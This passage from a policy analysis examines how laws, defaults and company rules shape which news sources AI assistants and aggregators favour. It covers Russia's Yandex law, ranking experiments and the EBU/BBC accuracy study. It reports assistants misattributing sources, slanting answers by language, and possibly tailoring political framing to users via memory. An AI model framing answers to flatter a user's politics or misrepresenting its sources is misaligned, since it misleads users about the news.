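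The sixth study covered 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more the models' answers in its language favoured its government compared with their answers in English. Messing, a co-author, repeated this with current models and found a correlation of -0.89 across 38 countries, close to a perfect negative correlation of -1. Countries with less press freedom also differ in many other ways, so the cross-country result would be weak evidence on its own, but together with the Llama experiment it makes a strong case. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) provides 118 million articles from state media, which researchers can now use to examine other governments more closely.

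Companies' safety mechanisms, as well as training text, may influence American models. OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026), a short AI-generated summary of other research, reports that these models often refuse to criticise leaders such as Xi Jinping but readily criticise democratic ones, and attributes this partly to those mechanisms.

No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to favour Chinese state media. Their content is free, plentiful and consistent in its wording, whereas many independent publishers charge readers or block the companies' crawlers. A prominence rule that changed only which pages an assistant retrieves would leave any slant from training in place. Waight and colleagues also found signs that official vaccine schedules influence what models say about vaccination, so the mechanism isn't limited to propaganda. A democracy could therefore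 give its public broadcaster some influence over assistants by opening the broadcaster's archive to AI companies, without imposing any requirement on them. European broadcasters would probably resist, because they want to control and be paid for that use.

### Russia's law on news aggregators

Yandex runs Russia's leading home-grown search engine, and for years its home page displayed five top news stories above the search box. In 2017 about 20 million people saw them every day. Yandex.News, the service that selected them, automatically ranked stories from thousands of outlets.

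In June 2016, the lower house of Russia's parliament voted 319 to 0 for a law on news aggregators (The Moscow Times, 2016). According to Richter's *New Aggregators restricted in picking news* (2016), the law makes an aggregator with more than one million daily users liable for the accuracy of publicly important content, unless it reproduces material word for word from media registered in Russia.

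The law therefore made it legally risky for Yandex to carry unregistered sources but safe to carry registered ones, without ordering it to promote anyone. Tatiana Isaeva, the head of Yandex.News, said the company couldn't check tens of thousands of sources and that aggregators would have to drop unlicensed media (Meduza's *Yandex considers refusing to aggregate news reports from unlicensed media* (2016)). That autumn Yandex told its partners to prove they had registered with Roskomnadzor, the state media regulator. Those that didn't would be dropped from the top five and the news pages from January 2017 but would stay in ordinary search results, according to Global Voices' *Russian Search Engine Will Only List Top News Stories from State-Registered Media* (2016). The BBC's Russian service and Meduza, a news site that Russian journalists run from Latvia, disappeared from the top five.

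The effect became visible within three months. On 26 March 2017 Russia had its largest protests in years, but The Moscow Times reported that they never reached Yandex's top five stories while they were under way. Alexei Navalny, who led the protests, accused Yandex of manually manipulating the list on state orders. Yandex admitted it had "lagged behind the picture of the day" but blamed the loss of sources under the new law. If Yandex was right, the law had kept the protests out of the top five without the state having to contact the company that day.

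### Fourteen outlets in the top news

Daucé and Loveluck (2021), in *Codes of conduct for algorithmic news recommendation*, measured how narrow Yandex's selection of top stories had become. Yandex's public database listed 7,107 sources in December 2019. In June 2020, the researchers collected 3,011 items by recording the top stories every two hours, and all of them came from 14 outlets. They found the same 14 when they extended the collection to December. The state news agency RIA Novosti came first with 494 items in June, and five state outlets together supplied about 37%.

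Concentration alone doesn't prove political control. Daucé and Loveluck cite an American study of Google's Top Stories in which 20 sources supplied more than half of 6,302 links. Over 650 other sources supplied the rest, whereas Yandex had no sources beyond its main ones. Several independent outlets that Russians shared widely on social networks in June 2020, including Meduza and Mediazona, never appeared in Yandex's top five.

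The law can't be the only cause of this, because registered newspapers such as Moskovskij Komsomolets were also missing. Yandex's ranking formula, which favored outlets that others often cited, must have narrowed the list further. The researchers have no count from before 2017 for comparison. Some of the damage had also happened inside the 14 outlets, most of which were privately owned. At several of them, including Lenta.ru and Gazeta.ru, new owners or managers had replaced the editorial teams with loyal journalists. An audit that only counted different owners would have rated the selection as fairly diverse.

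Officials had also learned to influence the ranking before the law existed. During Moscow's 2014 election campaign, according to an investigation by the news outlet RBC, the mayor's office had favourable stories rewritten for dozens of little-known local websites. The algorithm counted the rewrites as separate reports of an important event and moved the news to the top. An AI assistant that treats agreement between many websites as a sign of reliability could be manipulated in the same way.

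In 2021 Yandex began displaying the words "FOREIGN AGENT" beside outlets the state had designated as such. Meduza's *Yandex news aggregator starts warning Russian readers which sources are 'foreign agents'* (2021) quotes a lawyer who disputed that the law required aggregators to do this. Companies that depend on a government's goodwill may do more than it formally asks.

### Compulsory Russian software

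Russia also requires sellers to preinstall Russian software on smartphones, tablets and computers. In March 2021 the lower house approved penalties for selling devices without it. Daucé and Loveluck expected Yandex to benefit, because its apps compete with those Google puts on Android phones.

The economic argument, like the European one for prominence on smart TVs, is that a foreign company controls the device and domestic services need help to reach users. In Russia, though, the preinstallation law supports the aggregator law by giving a domestic company a better position on the device, where the aggregator law limits what that company can safely display.

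### The same techniques under different institutions

Most of the legal techniques in these laws have democratic counterparts.

| Technique | Democratic example | Chinese or Russian example |
|---|---|---|
| User threshold | Germany: one million users a month for media intermediaries | Russia: one million users a day for news aggregators |
| Favoured positions | UK: first five channel numbers for public service channels | China: front pages, hot searches and pop-ups for mainstream values |
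| Preinstallation | Flanders: the public broadcaster's app on televisions and car dashboards | Russia: domestic software on phones, tablets and computers |
| Special status for certain publishers | UK: protection for recognised news publishers from content-removal duties | Russia: no liability for exact copies from registered media |
| User choice | EU: a right to change the default settings of smart TVs | China: a right to switch off algorithmic recommendations |

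The differences from the British and German rules are mostly outside these provisions. An outlet that a British or German list omits loses a good position, but people can still find it. In Russia, Roskomnadzor also manages a blacklist of websites that internet providers must block, which has included opposition sites such as Grani.ru since 2014. China's rules promote some content and prohibit other content in the same text. When the alternatives are illegal, a right to change the default gives users little additional choice.

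The favoured media also differ in their independence from government. The BBC can criticise the ministers who gave it its place on the programme guide. The Russian outlets at the top of Yandex's page mostly belonged to the state or to owners loyal to it, so giving them prominence promoted the government.

Companies and publishers in democracies can also resist such rules. A teleshopping channel went to court over its exclusion from Germany's public value list, and Meta removed news from its Canadian platforms rather than pay for it. Yandex's founder talked of closing its news service if the aggregator law passed, but kept it open after parliament softened the bill slightly. A state-controlled bank held a special share in Yandex until 2019, and some observers told Daucé and Loveluck that the company avoided conflict to protect its taxi and food delivery businesses. The big AI companies are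 similarly vulnerable because they depend on governments for contracts, data centre permits and export licences.

It is therefore hard to judge how dangerous a law is from its wording. China's Article 11 is openly political, but the provision that narrowed Yandex's sources concerns only accuracy, registration and the number of users. A democratic parliament could pass a very similar provision in response to false news. The Russian provision's effect depended on who controlled registration and what happened to editors who had registered.

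## Experiments on ranking, defaults and source labels

Daucé and Loveluck's count of the outlets on Yandex's page shows what Russians could see there, but not how many opened the stories or believed them. A prominence rule can likewise change which sources people see without changing which ones they open, and people can open an article without learning much from it. Regulators can measure what people see fairly easily, for example as an exposure share, but the democratic case for prominence depends mostly on what people learn, which is much harder to measure.

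Experiments have found that position has a large effect on clicks and a smaller, less consistent effect on opinions. This pattern fits AI answers poorly, because people can take in the whole answer without opening any source.

### Search rankings and clicks

The cleanest evidence on clicks comes from *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024), which used a browser extension to rearrange results at random during people's everyday searches. More than 80 people used the extension over five months and made about 57,000 searches. When it moved Google's top result down one place, that result lost 42% of its clicks. When it moved the result down two places, the result lost more than half. On pages where adverts or shopping boxes also pushed the result down, the loss reached 66%.

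The extension randomized the order, so the loss must come from position rather than relevance. The participants were few and had agreed to install the software, and the experiment measured only clicks. But the effect is so large that a legal duty to put a source first on a results page would almost certainly bring it more visitors.

Position can also affect what people remember. *Nudges for news recommenders* (2025) reports a field experiment that tested whether placing environmental news articles more prominently or making them less complex would interest readers. Readers selected prominently placed articles more often, engaged with them more and recalled more. Making the articles less complex had none of these effects. Neither change made readers less satisfied. Recall is a modest kind of knowledge, but it is closer to the purpose of prominence rules than a click is.

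### Search rankings and votes

Whether ranking changes opinions is more disputed. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on election-related searches with 3,600 people in 39 countries. When the ranking favoured one candidate, the number of people supporting that candidate rose by 39%, for example from 100 to 139.

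An earlier experiment studied undecided voters in a real Indian election. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* reports an effect of about 12% and notes that 99.3% of participants were unaware of the manipulation. It also warns against applying the result to every undecided voter, since many people don't research candidates through a search engine. The effect may have been smaller because Indian voters also had a whole campaign to draw on.

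Some researchers have found no such effect. They gave people with mild opinions a balanced set of results on five debated topics and varied only the order. Attitudes changed by about the same amount however strongly the order favoured one side. Order may therefore have the most influence on people who know little about a choice and have no opinion yet.

Epstein and Robertson (2016) could remove the ranking effect completely only by alternating the results so that neither candidate kept the advantage. They compare this to an equal-time rule and suggest that companies could adopt it voluntarily or legislators could require it. Alternation is simple with two candidates, but a debate over tax reform may include six proposals, and somebody would have to decide which deserve a turn.

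### Default search engines and choice screens

Most people never choose their default search engine or an assistant's default sources. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the default search engine changes. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users, recorded their searches and randomly assigned them to groups.

Researchers required people in one group to choose a search engine and guided them through any change. Only 1.2% of the Google users chose Microsoft's Bing. The researchers offered people in another group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% accepted. After the two days, the researchers gave no further instructions. Bing's share among the Google users who had accepted fell gradually but was still 46% after two months.

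In the exit survey, 38% of those who had kept Bing said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy to. Some people could similarly come to prefer a news source that a rule made prominent, while others kept using it only because they hadn't bothered to change it. Both groups would count equally in audience figures, but only the first would be evidence that the rule had helped people find something they valued.

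Results from a third group support the idea that experience matters. These people were paid to use Bing for two weeks and then had to choose a search engine without payment. Of the Google users who had switched for $10, 33% stayed with Bing, compared with the 1.2% who chose it without having tried it.

Allcott and colleagues also used their results to simulate policies. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise its market share by 39 percentage points, but it would leave the average consumer worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would be using a search engine they liked less. Starting everyone on Bing and showing a choice screen later would take 15 points from Google with almost no loss to users. The sample consisted of paid survey-takers on desktop computers, who were richer and more educated than Americans in general, so the exact figures may not apply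 elsewhere.

The European Union has tried choice screens. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, estimates that a 2010 screen for Windows users lowered Internet Explorer's market share by about 2% at most. The screens that the Digital Markets Act has required since March 2024 lowered Google Search's share by less than 1% and Chrome's by less than 2.5%.

Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, describe the effects of the same Act as large. They compared Firefox use in the 27 member states with that in 43 other countries. From 15 months after the change, Firefox had 113% more daily users on Apple's mobile devices than it would have had without the screens, and 12% more on Android. The screen appeared on existing Apple devices, but mainly on new Android ones. Two of the researchers work for Mozilla, which makes Firefox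 and supplied the data, which cover only that browser.

The two findings are compatible, because a browser with a 1% share can double its users while the market leader loses only one percentage point. That result is disappointing for competition authorities, but a small regional broadcaster would welcome a doubled audience. The contrast between Apple and Android also suggests that a rule covering only new devices, as Australia's does for televisions, will take years to have its full effect.

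### News recommendations on YouTube

A recommendation feed has no fixed default, so Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, tried to influence the algorithm. They wanted to counter its tendency to recommend more entertainment to people who watch entertainment, and more videos from their own side to strong partisans. They used 8,600 automated accounts that imitated users, then ran an experiment with 2,142 frequent YouTube users. Adding news to an account's viewing history led YouTube to recommend more news, and real users then watched more of it.

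The extra news changed what people saw and watched, but had no detectable effect on the accuracy of their beliefs, their political participation or their hostility towards the other party. Short exposure to slanted recommendations on a purpose-built copy of YouTube likewise had limited effects on policy attitudes. A few weeks may be too short for such effects to appear, but the claim that prominent news on social media will produce better-informed voters needs stronger evidence.

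The experiment is also only an approximate test of the UK's proposal for social media. Yu and colleagues changed the information the algorithm had about each user, but YouTube's software still chose the videos. Under a prominence duty, the company would have to promote particular publishers, including to people who had shown no interest in them.

### Credibility labels and election panels

Labels give people information about a source without changing where it appears. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) added ratings of news sites to people's social media feeds and search results. They surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the browsing of 968 of them. After three weeks, they found no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sources. They also ruled out even small effects on whether people believed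 popular false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement.

Aslett and colleagues found only suggestive evidence of improvement among the people who had read the most misinformation, the group such labels are meant to help. On average, labels seem to have much less effect than position. A prominence duty that a company could satisfy by putting a "trusted" badge on a link near the bottom of the page would probably change very little.

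Official information panels combine a label with a prominent position. The closest large test of this combination was on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, when Facebook put a message at the top of about 60 million users' feeds. The message linked to polling places and had a button users could click to announce that they had voted. Facebook withheld it from a random group of about 600,000 people, so researchers at the University of California, San Diego, could compare turnout using public voting records. The message raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points when it included photographs of friends who had voted, but had no measurable effect without them.

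Even a panel in the best position on the page may therefore do little unless something about it motivates people to act. Voting is a demanding test because it requires a trip to a polling station, and a health panel might change beliefs more easily than behaviour. A platform can find out only by withholding the panel from a random group, as Facebook did. If everyone sees the panel, views and clicks can show whether people saw and used it, but not what they would have believed without it.

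### Whether people open the sources behind AI answers

The evidence on how people use AI answers is discouraging for publishers. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a page contained an AI Overview, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no overview. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was an overview.

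This comparison can't prove that the overviews caused the difference, because questions that trigger an overview may need fewer clicks anyway. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for the length and form of the query. They also note that a phone may not show any sources until the user taps "Show more". A cited broadcaster may then not even gain exposure.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment to test whether AI Overviews reduce clicks to outside websites. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 American Chrome users and assigned 374 of them to a browser extension that removed the overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that would have produced an overview, this group clicked on outside websites 0.61 times per search. The 396 people who still saw overviews did so 0.38 times, or 38% less. On other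 searches the groups did not differ meaningfully, as one would expect if the overviews caused the drop.

People without overviews were just as satisfied with their searches. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen add that links inside the overviews attracted only about 8% of all clicks. They argue that letting publishers opt out, or paying them per citation, would not replace the lost visits.

The loss of clicks occurred only when the overview was at the top of the page. That supports the German regulators' complaint that Google's summaries make journalism harder to find, and suggests that moving the summary below the links might satisfy their order. This evidence is inconclusive because Google chose the position of each overview, and searches with a lower overview may differ in other ways. Agarwal and Sen say that only an experiment that varied the position could isolate its effect.

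People open cited sources much more often when they search within a newspaper's own site. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 Washington Post readers in October and November 2024. All of them could search the newspaper's archive, and 10,922 also saw an AI answer above the usual results, citing up to five articles. This group opened a cited article after about 14% of searches, while their clicks on ordinary results fell by 21 percentage points. They opened fewer articles per search but searched more often, so they opened 6% more articles overall.

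They had also come to a news site, presumably to read news, and every link led to the same publisher. A prominence duty on a general assistant would apply in conditions closer to Google's, where people want an answer and several publishers compete for the few remaining clicks.

Lee and colleagues also report that readers with AI answers consumed 69% more "shared information", meaning topics that many other readers also encountered. Nearly all of the increase came from the answers, which the researchers counted as consumed once they appeared on the screen. When only opened articles are counted, shared topics reached 35.1% of these readers, slightly less than the 36.9% among readers without AI answers. The overall increase therefore may not answer the worry that chatbots will leave each reader with different information. The experiment is good evidence of what people saw, but it did not test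 what they learned.

### How far one-sided answers move opinions

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans mock search pages about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Some pages also had an AI summary that described only the benefits or only the harms.

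The summaries moved attitudes towards the side they presented by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 0.4 points on a six-point scale. They contained only information already in the results below, and people spent about the same time on pages with and without summaries, so the effect seems to come from framing. Summaries about harms also changed people's intentions and their views on policy, while those about benefits had no statistically significant effect on either.

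Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle had a smaller effect than including one at all. Top placement increased the effect on attitudes by about 0.17 standard deviations for summaries about harms and by 0.10 for summaries about benefits, though the second estimate is statistically uncertain. Position did not significantly affect intentions or policy views.

The participants looked at a static page with invented sources and answered questions straight afterwards, so the effect might fade over time or be weaker when people can click on the results. The effect also isn't universal. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) combined search results with AI-generated podcasts on controversial topics and found no statistically significant overall effect of one-sided material on attitudes.

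Conversations can have much larger effects when the assistant is trying to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to change their minds truthfully over three rounds of conversation. Among participants who received no warning about the chatbot, agreement with the belief fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34.4% abandoned it. An ordinary answer to an open question doesn't argue with the user, so its effect is probably closer to that of the search summaries.

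A small slant could still matter if it reaches enough people. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, model a social network in which an AI system slightly alters the posts people read. Each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the altered views of people around them:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i x_i(0) + (1-\lambda_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\, f(x_j(t))$$

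Here $x_i$ is a person's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, $\lambda_i$ is the weight they give their original view, $W_{ij}$ is how much person $j$ influences them, and $f$ is the change the AI makes. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5 with $\lambda_i = 0.2$, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 1. A single edit turns 0.5 into 0.55, but opinions eventually settle at about 0.64 because people keep reacting to posts that the AI has shifted. The model shows how a slant could grow, but nobody has measured this growth in a real population. It also describes AI that rewrites what people tell one another, rather than an assistant that answers their questions.

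### From ranked lists to written answers

The most reliable finding about lists is that people click on what is near the top. This finding probably still applies to the AI answer as a whole, since an overview at the top takes clicks from everything below it. It is much less useful for comparing the sources cited within the answer, because so few people click on any of them. A rule that moved a public broadcaster from the fourth citation to the first might have almost no effect, even though it might be easy to verify.

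For a broadcaster that wants an AI system to cite it, being among the few pages the model reads may matter more than its rank among them. *CITECHOICE* (2026) tested the effect of rank by swapping the positions of two documents among five search results. In a first set of 113 pairs, moving a document by two or more places seemed to increase its chance of a citation, but the estimates were very uncertain. In another 56 pairs, the effect was close to zero. A model can process all five results, whereas a person often stops at the first. Ranking in the wider search still determines which pages the model reads.

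Clicks also become a poor measure of use, because a user who reads an assistant's accurate paraphrase of a BBC investigation benefits from the BBC's work without visiting its website. This might serve the public purpose of a prominence rule quite well, even if it did little for the BBC's finances or its relationship with its audience.

There is stronger evidence that framing affects opinions than that the position of sources does. Xu, Dash and colleagues changed people's attitudes by altering the summary while keeping the sources the same. A duty about sources would work only if different sources led the assistant to write a different answer, or if the source names shown beside the answer influenced people. The experiment can't settle whether the names have that influence, because the researchers invented the sources to keep real reputations from affecting the results.

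Lee and colleagues propose experiments that separately vary the answer's content and the placement of citations while keeping the question and source articles fixed. To evaluate a prominence duty, researchers should also vary the sources. They could randomly add public service reports to the material an assistant reads, then test what people know about the subject a few weeks later. An AI company could run this experiment more cheaply than a television manufacturer could test a new home screen, because it can change the material for a random group of users without altering their devices.

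### Telling users that a placement is required by law

People may react differently to a source if they learn that the law put it there. The ranking experiments give mixed evidence on this. A warning that the results were biased cut the shift in voting preferences from 39% to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning cut it to 13.8%. But according to Communications of the ACM, people in earlier experiments who noticed the bias themselves were more likely to follow it, apparently because they thought there must be a good reason for it. People who notice a bias may differ from those who don't, so the warning results are the better guide.

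Suspicion of partisan bias seems especially damaging to a chatbot's persuasiveness. Before participants talked with ChatGPT, DiGiuseppe and Robison told some of them that its training data favoured sources on the other political side, and showed them a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party. This reduced persuasion by 28%. These participants wrote more and argued back more, and afterwards they trusted AI chatbots slightly less and were less willing to repeat the exercise. A message about general bias that AI companies try to correct reduced persuasion significantly less.

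Some people might find a notice about the duty reassuring, since a legal duty is different from partisan bias. But people who see the public broadcaster as belonging to the other side could react to "required by law" much as they would to the partisan warning, and they are often the people a trusted-news policy most needs to reach. Leaving out the notice would only postpone the problem, because the law and its list of beneficiaries would be public, and opponents could then describe the placement as hidden propaganda.

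Before adopting a rule, a regulator could test how each party's supporters react to different notices about a source. It could show participants the same answer and source with no notice, with a notice that the source was the most relevant, or with a notice that the law required it. If trust fell sharply among one party's supporters, the regulator would have reason to reconsider who chooses which sources benefit before deciding where to put the links.

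## How AI assistants select and frame sources today

Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), based on an international survey, reports that 10% of people get news from an AI chatbot in a given week, up from 7% in 2025, but only 1% call AI their main source of news. The survey covers standalone chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so it leaves out people who only read the AI summary above their search results, and there may be far more of them.

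### Who asks chatbots about the news

Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports that use of AI assistants for news isn't rising in the UK and the US, so the global figure overstates how urgent the problem is for British or American legislators.

Weekly use of chatbots for news is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Use also rises with interest in news, from 7% of people who aren't very interested to 19% of those who are extremely interested. The typical user therefore probably knows several news outlets already. Policies to promote trusted news are mainly meant for people who don't follow the news closely, but a duty on chatbots would currently reach few of them.

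42% of users ask follow-up questions about a story, 35% ask for the latest news and 34% ask for summaries. Someone who pastes in an article to summarize has already chosen the source, so defaults matter most for requests like "what's the latest on the tax reform?"

A third of users also ask chatbots whether a news source is reliable. This use ranks high in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey. A rule that made assistants list links to the BBC first would not affect how they described the BBC to someone who asked whether to trust it.

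Across 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. This suggests that somewhat under half of these users click regularly, which seems inconsistent with browsing data showing that people rarely clicked a source cited in AI Overviews. Differences between the products and chatbot users' unusually strong interest in news may explain part of the gap, but people also tend to overstate how often they check sources, so the browsing data are the better guide to what a cited publisher can expect.

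### The broadcasters' accuracy study

The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a second, much larger round of the BBC research that the British government cites in its Green Paper. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions came from audiences and ranged from "Is Türkiye in the EU?" to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?"

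Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, whether the assistant had added a slant that its source lacked, and whether a non-expert would get enough context. On each point they could record no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know".

Evaluators found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and at least a minor one in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. These included claims that the cited page didn't support, unverifiable claims about sources, and answers with no sources at all. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and missing context affected 14%.

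The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), describes the 45% as how often assistants "misrepresent" the news. That is too strong, because an entirely correct answer without a link could count toward the 45%. The 20% for accuracy is closer to what most people would call misrepresentation.

The four products differed greatly in one respect:

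| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

All four assistants made factual mistakes at similar rates, between 18% and 22%, but Gemini was much worse at showing where its claims came from. The other three companies kept serious sourcing problems below 25% in mid-2025, so a legal attribution duty set at that level would have been technically feasible.

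The raters worked for organisations that want more control over their content and more prominence in AI products, and the EBU and BBC use the results to call for both. This is a reason to be cautious about borderline ratings, such as whether an answer gave enough context. It matters less for the most obvious errors, which anyone can check. For example, several assistants named Francis as the current Pope weeks after his death, and one gave the date of his death in the same answer.

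The results are also old. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o at the time, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since. The share of the BBC's own answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in about six months, which suggests the assistants were changing quickly. The two rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers, and the questions weren't identical. But the BBC used paid versions of several assistants in the first round and free ones in the second, which would tend to hide some of the improvement. Today's error rates are probably lower, so the 45% figure should not be the basis for a law.

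### When the prompt names a broadcaster

Each question in the study began with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible" (DW is Germany's international broadcaster), so the study can't show which outlets the assistants would choose by default, how concentrated those choices would be, or whether assistants cite publishers with licensing deals more often. To find out, researchers would have to drop the request, repeat each question many times and record every source, much as Daucé and Loveluck did with Yandex's top stories.

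But the request makes the study a rough trial of something else. An AI company that had to favour its national broadcaster might well comply by adding a similar sentence to its standing instructions, and the examples suggest what could go wrong:

- Copilot, asked about bird flu, reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006.
- Gemini, asked by Radio France whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, relied on a satirical radio segment and presented the jokes as fact. Its link led to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.
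- Copilot supported an answer on the same subject with a photo gallery from the German broadcaster ZDF, although ZDF had published more relevant reports.

In all three cases the assistant used the right broadcaster but the wrong item. A public broadcaster's archive contains satire, opinion and outdated news as well as current reporting, so a duty that named only the broadcaster would leave the hardest part of the selection, choosing the item, to the company's software.

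The mistake may also reduce trust in the broadcaster. In separate BBC research, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Some broadcasters might benefit from less prominence in AI answers until such errors become rare.

### How framing varies

The study offers some evidence on framing, because the journalists checked answers for one-sidedness as well as factual errors. Excluding sourcing problems, they found significant issues in 40% of answers about Orbán and 38% of answers to "Is climate change getting better?", compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Some factual questions were also difficult, however, and 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll had problems because the toll kept changing.

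Assistants sometimes slanted answers by presenting opinion as fact. An answer from ChatGPT to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE stated, without attribution, that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics". A newspaper would normally attribute that judgement to someone or print it as analysis. At the BBC, the share of answers with this problem fell from 12% to 3% between the two rounds, so companies can evidently reduce it without any law.

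The broadcasters' figures can't confirm the language effect that Waight and colleagues found, because different journalists rated the answers in each language. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 47% of the answers the BBC rated, far below its 72% overall, but the gap could reflect better performance in English, the BBC's additional questions or more lenient raters.

An assistant with memory can also vary its framing from one user to the next. A person who once mentioned volunteering for a left-wing party might get a different account of a tax reform than a neighbour who never did. Neither would know, since each sees only one answer. Whether this happens depends partly on rules AI companies write themselves.

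### Contracts, search partners and publishers' choices

No single company sets all the defaults. The first default is which assistant opens when someone presses a button on a phone, and that often depends on a contract. Apple has agreed to use Google's Gemini for a revamped Siri, according to a news report cited by KGI (2026), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University. Many people will then get answers from a Google model without having chosen one.

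The assistant's developer next decides when to search and whose search engine to use. Google, for instance, doesn't show AI Overviews for some breaking news and instead displays a row of original reports called Top Stories. The Reuters Institute gives the example of British searches about the Iran war, in which queries about the latest events produced no overview but background questions did. Leaving out the overview may help a newspaper more than a better position among the overview's links would, because readers see the newspaper's headline with no summary above it.

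Publishers also affect the selection. An outlet that blocks an assistant's crawler makes its articles harder to cite, while one that signs a licence may give the assistant material that competitors withhold. A licence could therefore increase an outlet's share of citations even if the contract doesn't guarantee preferential treatment. If the best newspapers withdraw and nobody replaces them, answers will rely more on sources that remain free, such as press releases, government websites and state media.

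Finally, other businesses build products on the same models. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. A regulator that imposed a duty on OpenAI alone would have to decide whether that duty also covered a bank's customer service bot or a political party's campaign assistant.

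### What the companies' rules require

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. The new version retires most of the detailed style guidance and groups the rest under five values, including honesty and respect for human agency. It keeps a strong default that models should be objective, according to *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), an article for a Taiwanese news service. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what the user prefers.

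Under OpenAI's rules, an assistant should give the same objective account of a tax reform to anyone who asks about it, including a volunteer for a left-wing party. If someone asks for the best conservative case against the reform, the assistant should provide it. But a campaign group could build an assistant that always argued the group's side, as long as it stayed within OpenAI's other rules.

This default is a sensible protection against assistants that flatter each user's politics, though it will be hard to apply consistently. OpenAI also added guidance on how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads this as an instruction to use that context silently or naturally where possible. This makes conversations smoother, but users may not notice when a memory has influenced the choice of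 facts, and tailoring an explanation to someone's knowledge is hard to separate from tailoring it to their politics.

The word "objective" leaves some framing choices open. Two accounts of a tax reform can both be accurate even if one starts with growth and the other with inequality. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. He is criticizing the document in general, but political framing is one area where such cases arise.

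Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules, but it is fairly specific about politics. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust this default. Anthropic also rejects false balance, so where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people won't like it.

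The framing then depends on which questions count as contested. For example, an assistant could reasonably present the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves as open to debate or as mistaken. Both companies leave that decision to their models and the people who train them. Neither set of principles, as described here, gives any kind of news outlet a right to appear.

The companies have good commercial reasons to avoid an obvious slant, since they want customers from every party. But a company can change its promises, and it decides for itself whether it has kept them. 林 reports that OpenAI has admitted its current models don't yet fully follow the new Spec. Outsiders can cite the text to criticize the company publicly, which has some value, but they can't demand test results or a correction, as Ofcom can under the British radio rules.

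### The UK requirement on Google

Some of the rules on sources are now law, but only for Google in the UK. In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google had "strategic market status" in general search, meaning substantial and entrenched market power. This lets the CMA impose rules of conduct on Google. The first set, explained in the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), took effect on 3 December 2026.

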